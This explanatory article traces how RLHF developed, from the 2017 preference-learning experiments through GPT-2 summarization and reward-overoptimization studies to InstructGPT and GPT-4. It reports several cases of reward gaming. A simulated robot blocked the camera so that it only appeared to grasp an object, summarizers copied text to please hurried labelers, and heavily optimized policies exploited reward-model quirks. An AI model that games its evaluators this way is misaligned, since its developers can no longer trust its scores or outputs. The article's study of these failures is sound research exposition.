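# How training on human preferences made GPT-4 and ChatGPT useful

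## From predicting the next token to training on human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of which of its outputs are better. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used it on GPT-4, the large language model it released in March 2023. Jerry Tworek, then OpenAI's vice president of research, recalled in The MAD Podcast's *How GPT-5 Thinks* (2025) that GPT-4 seemed underwhelming at first and that RLHF made it useful. According to Kowalski's second-hand summary of the interview, *GPT-5 ≈ o3.1! OpenAI Details Thinking Mechanism*, the problem was that the model's long answers lacked coherence before RLHF.

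OpenAI disclosed in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that the model first learned to predict the next token of documents and then went through RLHF, but it withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The method is still known in outline. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used everything the company had built for its earlier instruction-following models. OpenAI researchers had described those models, called InstructGPT, in detail a year before GPT-4 came out.

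### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so it computed 50,257 probabilities at every position in the sequence.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. It adjusts the model's internal weights, over an enormous amount of existing text, so that the token that really does come next gets a higher probability. The number to be minimized, the loss, is at each position

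loss = −log p(actual next token, given all the tokens before it)

Suppose a model is predicting the last word of "She put the kettle on and made some tea". If it gives "tea" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 (using natural logarithms). At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so ruling out tokens that sometimes occur greatly increases a model's loss. Over many texts, a model gets the lowest average loss by giving each token a probability equal to how often it follows that kind of context. Schulman told Patel that this is why pretrained models end up well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities match how often things turn out to be true.

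The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the token losses add up to the document's negative log probability. Every token has the same weight in that sum, whether it is a comma or part of an argument's conclusion.

The model generates text in a loop. A program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the model. This repeats until the model produces an end token or the text reaches a length limit. A 300-word answer takes roughly 400 draws, and the loop never revises earlier tokens. In pretraining, the preceding text always already exists and was usually written by a person, but during generation more and more of it is the model's own output, which matters a good deal for long answers.

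A base model, which has only been trained to predict the next token, continues the text it is given, and the continuation may not answer the user's question. Take the prompt "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" On the web, that line might be the heading of a household advice page, followed by an answer. It might also be one entry in a list of questions, where a likely continuation is "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" Or it might open a forum post that continues "My mother-in-law is coming on Sunday and". All of these are good predictions, and the training loss does not favor the one the user wanted.

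GPT-3, the base model OpenAI released in 2020, behaved like this. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributed its faults partly to its having learned to predict the next word of Internet text rather than to perform the user's task. In one example from the post, someone asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and it produced more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is very different from doing a task that someone wants done.

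Users could get around the problem by writing a prompt, often with several worked examples, that made a good answer the most natural continuation. This took skill, and GPT-4's base version was still hard to use, even for the outside specialists OpenAI had recruited to look for dangerous behavior. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's account of the model's risks, gives this difficulty as the reason for analyzing two fine-tuned versions instead.

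### Example answers and preference comparisons

The standard recipe comes from the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022). It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, wrote good answers to a collection of prompts, and GPT-3 was then trained on those answers. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but on different text. After enough examples of questions followed by answers, an answer becomes the likely continuation of a question.

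SFT raises the probability of the answers that labelers wrote, but it gives the model no direct information about the quality of its own answers, some of which are much better than others. The next step provides this information by having a labeler compare several of the model's answers to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank between four and nine answers at a time. A single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

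Labelers compare responses rather than giving each one a mark out of ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper this method grew out of, found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. Comparing is also easier than writing, since plenty of people who could not write a good sonnet can tell which of two is better.

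### The reward model

Comparisons from people are too slow and expensive to guide every step of training, so a second network, called the reward model, learns to predict them. Ouyang and colleagues built theirs from a model that had been through SFT. They removed its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, and trained the model to take a prompt and a complete answer and output a single score for the whole answer.

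Labelers never supply these scores. The link between scores and comparisons is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a person prefers A. A gap of 1 in A's favor gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that a person prefers A. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other. One point of reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

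Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula assigns high probability to the preferences people expressed. For each comparison, the loss is −log P(the answer the labeler preferred). If the model scored that answer 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scored that answer 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the update raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's. The loss has the same form as in pretraining, but it applies to an entire answer instead of a single token.

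The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0. The best-fitting gap depends on how labelers split between two answers, not on how strongly each of them felt. If they split 73 to 27, the gap is 1.

Labelers often disagree about which response is better. In the InstructGPT project, those who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the labelers predicted those same people's choices with about 72% accuracy, and the choices of labelers left out of the training with about 70%. A reward model therefore predicts one labeler's preferences about as well as another labeler would. These are the preferences of a few dozen contractors following OpenAI's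 instructions, which Ouyang and colleagues distinguish from "human values" in any broader sense.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the last step, the language model is trained with reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning means learning from rewards by trial and error, and it trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action. Here the policy is the language model, each action is a token, and the model receives a single reward when the answer is complete.

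OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), published by Schulman and colleagues in 2017. In each round, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, estimates the final score from each unfinished answer. If an answer scores above the estimate, the update makes its tokens more probable in the contexts where they occurred, and if it scores below, the update makes them less probable. PPO limits the size of these changes. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction (commonly 20%) from its value when the policy wrote the answer, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective. The policy then writes a new batch of answers.

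Small updates can still add up to a large change, and a large change is dangerous because the reward model is only an approximation. It learned from comparisons between fairly ordinary answers. A policy that moves far from those can reach text that gets a high score and that no person would like. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the SFT model. Leaving aside a further term they added to protect the model's other abilities, the policy is to maximize

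expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of log(p_policy(answer) / p_start(answer)) over answers the policy writes. Training multiplies this by a coefficient, beta (β), and subtracts the result from the reward. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give a certain answer, the logarithm is 2.3. With β at 0.5, a value chosen here for easy arithmetic, the penalty for that answer is 1.15 points of reward. Since the log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, the penalty can also be split up by token. Ouyang and colleagues applied it that way, while the reward model scored the whole answer.

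The policy that maximizes this objective exactly has a simple form:

p_best(answer) = p_start(answer) × exp(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Of two answers that the starting model was equally likely to give, the one that scores a point higher becomes exp(1/β) times as likely as the other, or 7.4 times with β at 0.5. As β shrinks the preference sharpens, and as it grows the policy stays close to where it began. PPO only approximates this optimum. But the formula makes plain how much depends on the starting model, because the reward multiplies probabilities that are already there.

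This fits OpenAI's 2022 description of InstructGPT. The company wrote that one way to think of the procedure is that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting, since it used less than 2% as much computation and data as pretraining. If the same holds for GPT-4, RLHF probably got the model to usually write the long, coherent answers that the base model wrote only some of the time, rather than teaching it to write them from nothing.

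These steps can be repeated. Labelers compare answers from the improved policy, and developers use those comparisons to train a new reward model and then train the policy again. However, most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT came from SFT models.

### Where the method came from

Schulman told Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, that the first work resembling OpenAI's later practice was the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which did not involve language. Researchers at OpenAI and the London laboratory DeepMind wanted to train agents toward goals that people can recognize but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. In their best-known example, they trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do a backflip. A person watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The researchers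 used the Bradley-Terry formula to train a reward model on these choices, and they trained the robot to maximize the predicted reward while the comparisons continued.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a flip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Meanwhile, the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the flip by hand, but it produced a less elegant one.

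The team hid the score on tasks that already had one, to measure how much worse the agents did without it. With 700 human comparisons, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. In the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the game's own score with a comparable algorithm, because people rewarded any progress toward passing another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

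The paper also gives early evidence on two issues that recur with language models, how much people are shown for each judgment and how agents exploit an imperfect reward. The reward model learned considerably more from each comparison of clips than from each comparison of single frames, and in the Atari games people often found longer clips easier to compare because they gave more context. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and kept up the same volley indefinitely. In another case that OpenAI reported, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the evaluator to be grasping it.

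### Dates

Kowalski credits RLHF on GPT-4 with giving the world its "ChatGPT moment". That cannot be right as it stands, because ChatGPT came out on an earlier model, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 joined it three and a half months later. The order of events was this:

- 2020: OpenAI released GPT-3.
- January 27, 2022: OpenAI announced that InstructGPT had become the default on its API, the service through which programmers use its models.
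- August 2022: GPT-4 finished pretraining. OpenAI gives the month in its system card.
- November 30, 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, built on GPT-3.5.
- February 7, 2023: Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that ran on an early version of GPT-4.
- March 14, 2023: OpenAI released GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that it went to subscribers of the paid service ChatGPT Plus and to businesses buying access through the API.

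## First trials on language models: GPT-2 in 2019 and Reddit summaries in 2020

OpenAI researchers moved from simulated robots to text in 2019. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied RLHF to a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable weights inside a network. Labelers hired through Scale AI, a data-labeling company, read a passage and four possible outputs and picked the best one. The reward model learned from these choices through a wider form of the Bradley-Terry formula:

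P(A picked) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB) + exp(rC) + exp(rD))

If four outputs have equal scores, each has a 25% chance of being chosen. If one scores 1 point above the other three, which are tied, its chance is 48%. The training worked quickly on writing style, but on summaries it produced a model that the labelers liked and the researchers did not.

### Writing in a given style

In the style tasks, GPT-2 received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote about 24 more. Labelers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. They preferred continuations from GPT-2 trained on 5,000 of these comparisons to the original model's for 88% of excerpts in the happiness task and 86% in the description task. Training on 20,000 comparisons gave no better results.

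In one sample, three characters walk up to the counter of a police station. The original GPT-2 had one of them ask to speak to an officer. The fine-tuned model had the constable stand up and smile, "obviously pleased to see them".

The researchers also trained a model on an automatic measure of happiness, a classifier trained to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices for 77% of excerpts. When the researchers trained on the automatic measure without a KL penalty, the model produced nonsense like "These These These sound flowed instantly".

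### Summaries that mostly copied

For the summarization tasks, the researchers used news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, or "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The main models learned from 60,000 comparisons. In the final evaluation, three labelers voted on each of 1,024 texts from each source. The RLHF model beat a supervised version of GPT-2 on 97% of the Reddit posts and 80% of the news articles, and beat the human-written summaries on 96% and 84%, respectively.

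These results were suspiciously good for a small model. A script that copied the first three sentences of each text also beat the human-written summaries, on 97% of the Reddit posts and 89% of the articles. It beat the RLHF model too, on 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

The RLHF model also mostly copied from the source text. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports how many of each model's sentences appeared word for word in the source. The researchers also read 30 summaries per model from each dataset and counted how many contained only statements supported by the source.

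| Model | News: sentences copied | News: accurate summaries | Reddit: sentences copied | Reddit: accurate summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without fine-tuning | 8% | 6 of 30 | 4% | 6 of 30 |
| SFT | 16% | 19 of 30 | 3% | 8 of 30 |
| RLHF | 98% | 29 of 30 | 71% | 26 of 30 |
| SFT, then RLHF | 30% | 20 of 30 | 6% | 11 of 30 |

Copying helped keep summaries accurate. When GPT-2 paraphrased, it often swapped names or ran sentences together in ways that made them false, while a sentence copied whole from an article usually stays true. Labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy, and those instructions did not mention copying. The original GPT-2 copied occasionally, and those summaries tended to be accurate. Training made copying more likely. The model also learned to copy somewhat selectively. It began its summary with the first three words of a Reddit post 28% of the time, but only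 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "okay".

Accuracy only partly explains the preference for copying, because labelers also chose copied sentences over human-written summaries that the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the main point. OpenAI attributed this to haste. Labelers can quickly see whether a sentence comes from the source, but they have to read carefully to judge a paraphrase, so those in a hurry could follow the rule "if the summary copies, then select it."

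The agreement rates give some support to this explanation. On Reddit summaries, two labelers picked the same one of four outputs 46% of the time, two researchers 61% of the time, and a labeler and a researcher only 38% of the time. If the labelers had been careless at random, they would have agreed with one another less than with the researchers. This happened in the happiness task, where two labelers agreed 38% of the time and a labeler and a researcher 44%. The margins of error are as large as five points, so this is only weak evidence that the labelers of summaries shared a habit. Schulman later said on the podcast Talk RL that random noise in human ratings worries him less than consistent biases, since a large noisy dataset can be as good as a smaller clean one.

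The researchers' method of collecting comparisons made such a habit hard to catch. They retrained the reward model throughout each run on outputs from the current policy, so labelers had to return their labels within about 30 minutes. The researchers often discovered a drop in label quality only after the run had ended.

### A flipped sign

During the same project, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favored the text with the lowest scores. According to Ziegler and colleagues, this would usually produce gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The combined effect was to keep the text natural while driving its score down, as if the model had been set to maximize

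−reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The task was to write happy continuations, and the instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord that workers on Toyota's assembly lines can pull to stop production.

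The error made the model very good at the opposite of its task, whereas software errors in machine learning usually make a model worse at its task. The reward model had learned what labelers liked and disliked, and the algorithm moved the policy in whichever direction the sign of the reward indicated. As a result, an instruction meant to keep explicit text out led the policy to produce it.

### Reddit summaries with closer supervision

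Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), a team that included most of the 2019 authors, returned to summarization in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained on Reddit alone. They selected 123,169 of about 3 million posts, keeping only those whose posters had written a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on the comparisons. More than half came from a single forum about relationships. The models followed the design of GPT-3 and had 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters. Each went through SFT on the Reddit users' summaries before RLHF, whereas the main 2019 summarizers had gone straight from pretraining to RLHF.

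The researchers also worked much more closely with their labelers. They collected comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model between batches, which removed the 30-minute deadline. They paid labelers by the hour. Candidates first received paid training on examples the researchers had already judged. After that, labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room or during office hours, and the researchers dismissed the weakest performers. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what each of the two summaries seemed to mean, because a reader who already knows the story easily overlooks ambiguities.

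Labelers spent thousands of hours on the training set of 64,832 comparisons. Each comparison was a choice between two summaries, so random choices would agree 50% of the time. On one subset, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Across the whole training set, labelers agreed with researchers an estimated 73% of the time.

In the final evaluation, labelers compared the models' summaries with ones written by the posts' authors. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. For the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model, the figure was roughly 70%. This time, RLHF did not increase copying. By a measure based on shared word pairs, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries overlapped with the posts by 46%, compared with 49% for the supervised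 model of the same size.

The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which can include more of the post, so length might have explained the result. To check, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted each choice from the sources of the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. With that logarithm set to zero, meaning equal lengths, they estimated that labelers would still prefer the larger RLHF model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length accounted for about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

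The comparison with supervised learning has another weakness. The supervised models imitated ordinary Reddit users, while the RLHF models also benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labelers. A fair test would have had labelers spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries for SFT, but the researchers considered this too expensive. The 61% and 43% therefore show that RLHF beat imitation of the available summaries, but not how it would compare with imitation of carefully written ones.

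Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The larger RLHF model's summaries received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model's and 23% for those that the posters wrote. The biggest gain was in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary included. Coherence was high for every model, including those without RLHF. A model has little room to become incoherent in a summary of under 48 tokens, so this trial provides little direct evidence about the problem that OpenAI's researchers later described in GPT-4. But the paper predicted that RLHF would be particularly important for long texts, where a model trained only to imitate can drift away from the kind of text it learned from.

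### Overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far they could optimize a policy against a reward model before the model stopped being a useful guide. They trained several policies against one of their earlier reward models, changing only the strength of the KL penalty, and had labelers compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the reward model's scores into a predicted win rate for each policy.

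With a small amount of optimization, the summaries improved as predicted. As the policies moved further from the starting model, the predicted win rate kept rising but the actual one leveled off and then fell, a problem called reward overoptimization. Eventually, people liked higher-scoring summaries less than lower-scoring ones.

The project's main RLHF models had a KL divergence of 14 to 18 from their starting models. The paper also prints summaries from a policy with a divergence of 250. When a Reddit user wrote that a replacement at work spent all day watching Netflix, this policy's summary began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" The policy used nearly the same phrases to summarize posts about a broken fridge, a roommate's rent and a wish to take up gymnastics. Most of its summaries ended with a plea such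 as "pls halp", but they still conveyed the gist of the posts.

Some of this probably came from quirks in the reward model. The researchers tested their final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model on posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. About two thirds of the time, it scored a human-written summary higher with "What should I do?" added at the end than without it. Most of the training posts were about relationships, where such a question often belongs. This small bias does little harm when the reward model compares ordinary summaries, but a policy trained heavily to raise its scores can learn to end every summary with a request for help.

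Automatic scores have the same problem. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a human-written summary, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with their reward models.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Plotting such curves precisely takes more human comparisons than most projects can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the true one, which they called the "gold" score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against each small model and tracked both that model's score and the gold score.

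They did this in two ways, with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With constants a and b fitted to each curve, the gold score followed

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a governs the early improvement and b the later decline. The formulas put the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning formula, the gain falls back to zero when d reaches 2.7 times its value at the peak, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times its peak value. This formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test, because the researchers chose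 it using values of n up to 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Policies overoptimized less against larger reward models. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a stayed almost the same for all reward model sizes, while b fell smoothly as size increased, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less from training, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. In this setup, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

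Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers far past the point where length helps. Simple random noise would slow the gains in quality without reversing them. If the score were true quality plus noise, with both following bell curves and varying equally, selecting high scores would partly select lucky noise. Each extra point of score would then bring only half a point of quality, but quality would still rise.

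Collecting new comparisons can delay the decline. If developers cover the same total distance d in k rounds, training a new reward model each time, the formula predicts an extra gain of b × d × log k. This prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round, and it cannot hold as k grows indefinitely.

None of this would have caught the copying by the 2019 summarizers. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels, and noted that those labels can also differ from what people really want. The 2019 summarizers satisfied their labelers, but the labelers' choices departed from the researchers' intentions. A better reward model would have learned those choices more exactly.

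Later work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement learning formula fit those results well, although a simple quadratic in d fit them about equally well. According to the summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less under these methods than one with 1 billion. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern persists across training methods and model sizes.

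The most recent addition concerns the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much true quality can improve when a policy with a KL divergence of K learns from M comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M, moving further from the starting model adds nothing. Developers then need more comparisons, but these help very slowly. When data is the limit, squaring the number of comparisons, say from 1,000 to a million, raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. Tests of the dependence on M used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels contained no noise, though for the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well. The tests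 did not use human labelers or train a policy.

### What changed between the two trials

The number of comparisons hardly changed, from 60,000 choices among four summaries in 2019 to about 65,000 choices between two in 2020. Several other things changed at once, and nobody has rerun the 2020 experiment with the 2019 labels, so we can only roughly estimate how much each change contributed to the improvement.

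Better labels have the most direct evidence. In 2019, labelers almost always preferred the opening sentences of a Reddit post to the author's own summary, but labelers in 2020 gave copied openings poor ratings. The two evaluations differed in how they selected posts and in their rules on length, but a reversal this large suggests that labelers were judging by different standards. Ziegler and colleagues had also named data quality as their limiting factor before the second trial began.

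The 2019 labelers may have been less wrong about news summaries than they seemed. The 2020 labelers also preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary, and this time the researchers checked the judgments and found them reasonable. In 20 cases where the labelers strongly preferred the opening sentences, 13 of the reference summaries left out a key point, often because they assumed that readers had seen the headline, and 10 contained information that was not in the article.

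In 2019, the team tried collecting all its comparisons from the original GPT-2 before training, and the resulting model lost to the continuously updated one on about 65% of texts. The 2020 team avoided this problem by collecting comparisons in batches, with later batches including summaries from newer versions of the model. The batches also gave the researchers time to check labels and talk to labelers, so much of their benefit is hard to separate from that of better data.

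Starting from a supervised model probably helped too. In the 2019 trial, it had already cut the share of copied sentences on Reddit from 71% to 6%. But on 80% of posts, labelers preferred the model that copied more, so a better starting point could not make up for labels that rewarded copying.

Model size improved the results but was not the main reason for them. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the size of the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.8%, compared with 1.1% for doubling the data, and labelers preferred the larger policy's summaries. But the smaller policy had less than twice as many parameters as the 2019 GPT-2 model, and labelers still preferred its summaries to those written by Reddit users and by a supervised model ten times its size.

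## InstructGPT: the method applied to GPT-3 in 2022

After the summarization trials, OpenAI's researchers built InstructGPT by using the same method to train GPT-3 to handle almost anything its customers might ask for. Their paper is the best source on what each stage of training contributed.

### What GPT-3 did with instructions

In Arize's *OpenAI on Reinforcement Learning With Human Feedback (RLHF)*, Long Ouyang, first author of the InstructGPT paper, gave an example of the prompting GPT-3 required. To summarize a news article, a user would paste in a few other articles with their summaries, then the new article, then "tldr".

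GPT-3 often responded to a plain request with something other than what the person wanted. Ouyang and colleagues printed one sample in which the prompt contained a recipe for stuffed zucchini and asked for a shopping list. GPT-3 added the next step of the recipe. When asked in French for a short story about a time-traveling frog, it wrote three more story assignments in French. InstructGPT wrote both the story and the shopping list, but it put a baking instruction at the top of the list and made up quantities, such as eight zucchini and a pound of beef.

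### The labelers and their data

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. It screened them partly on whether they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, about three quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%).

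Most of the prompts came from customers trying an earlier InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations and released in January 2021. Labelers had to write prompts for training that earlier model because customers seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions. The researchers took no more than 200 prompts from any one user and tested the models on prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. About 46% of the prompts in the ranking data asked for a piece of writing, such as an advertisement or a story. Only about 18% asked for classification or question answering, which are common in academic tests.

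The three training sets were:

| Stage | Prompts | Written by labelers | From customers | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | an example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | a ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | nothing |

The example answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for the labelers' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts, so SFT trained GPT-3 on few long answers. During PPO, the model could write answers of up to about 1,000 tokens, and the reward model scored each one.

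While producing training data, labelers put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers reversed that order for the final evaluations. Some samples show the effect of putting helpfulness first in training. When a prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 listed more questions, including how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave tips for stealing.

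### Turning rankings into a reward

A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so the 33,207 rankings contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers discarded any ties. The summarization project had used about 65,000 comparisons.

These comparisons are far from independent, because each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing each ranking as a unit and averaging over its pairs:

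loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × sum of log P(the higher-ranked answer preferred)

where P is the Bradley-Terry probability. This also saved computation, since the reward model had to read each answer only once.

Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could fit the comparisons better, but its training was less stable and PPO would have needed much more compute.

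In PPO, each policy wrote 256,000 answers, or about eight per prompt. The researchers set β, the strength of the KL penalty, to 0.02. Labelers gave poor ratings to models trained with β at 0 or at 2. The formula for the ideal policy suggests why 2 is too high. With that setting, scoring one point higher than another answer makes an answer only exp(1/2), or about 1.6, times as likely relative to the other as it was before training. At 0.02, that factor is exp(50), and the ideal policy would nearly always give the highest-scoring answer. PPO presumably stopped far short of this, so the limited length of training probably did as much as the penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point.

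### What rankings added to demonstrations

Labelers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Some of that advantage came from GPT-3's need for careful prompting. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to put before the user's request that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and they used the text that the reward model scored highest. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given this text.

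The comparison with SFT is a better test of RLHF, because both models had learned from demonstrations. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the SFT model of the same size 73% of the time, so the rankings added a good deal. But the rankings took a lot of additional human work, and as in the summarization trials, the researchers did not test using that effort to collect more demonstrations instead.

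The choice of examples also mattered. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks. Labelers preferred the FLAN model to the SFT model only 30% of the time, and the T0 model only 27% of the time, although the SFT model had learned from fewer than 13,000 prompts. Customers mostly wanted open-ended writing, while FLAN and T0 consist mainly of tasks that a program can grade.

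The win rates do not combine neatly enough to divide the total improvement into one part from demonstrations and another from rankings. InstructGPT beat the SFT model 73% of the time, and the SFT model beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry formula held exactly, InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it won 78% in the direct comparison.

Labelers preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate in two checks. In one, the labelers had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. In the other, they judged answers to prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, which should have favored the older model.

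### Invented facts

The results for accuracy were more mixed. In closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a text, the answer should contain only information from the prompt. GPT-3 made something up in 41% of its answers to these tasks, compared with 21% for InstructGPT. A chart in OpenAI's announcement of the models, which combines the model sizes, shows 41% for GPT-3, 17% for InstructGPT and 8% for the SFT models. By this measure, training on demonstrations alone worked best, and the later training undid some of the improvement.

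On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, GPT-3 gave answers that were both true and informative 22% of the time, the SFT models 21% and InstructGPT 41%.

Both results would make sense if the SFT models tended to say less. An answer that adds little is less likely to contain an invented fact, but also less likely to be informative. In one of the TruthfulQA tests, the models were instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. Automatic scoring rated 85% of the largest SFT model's answers as true, but only 21% as both true and informative. The model may have learned to say little from the labelers' short demonstrations, though the researchers did not test that.

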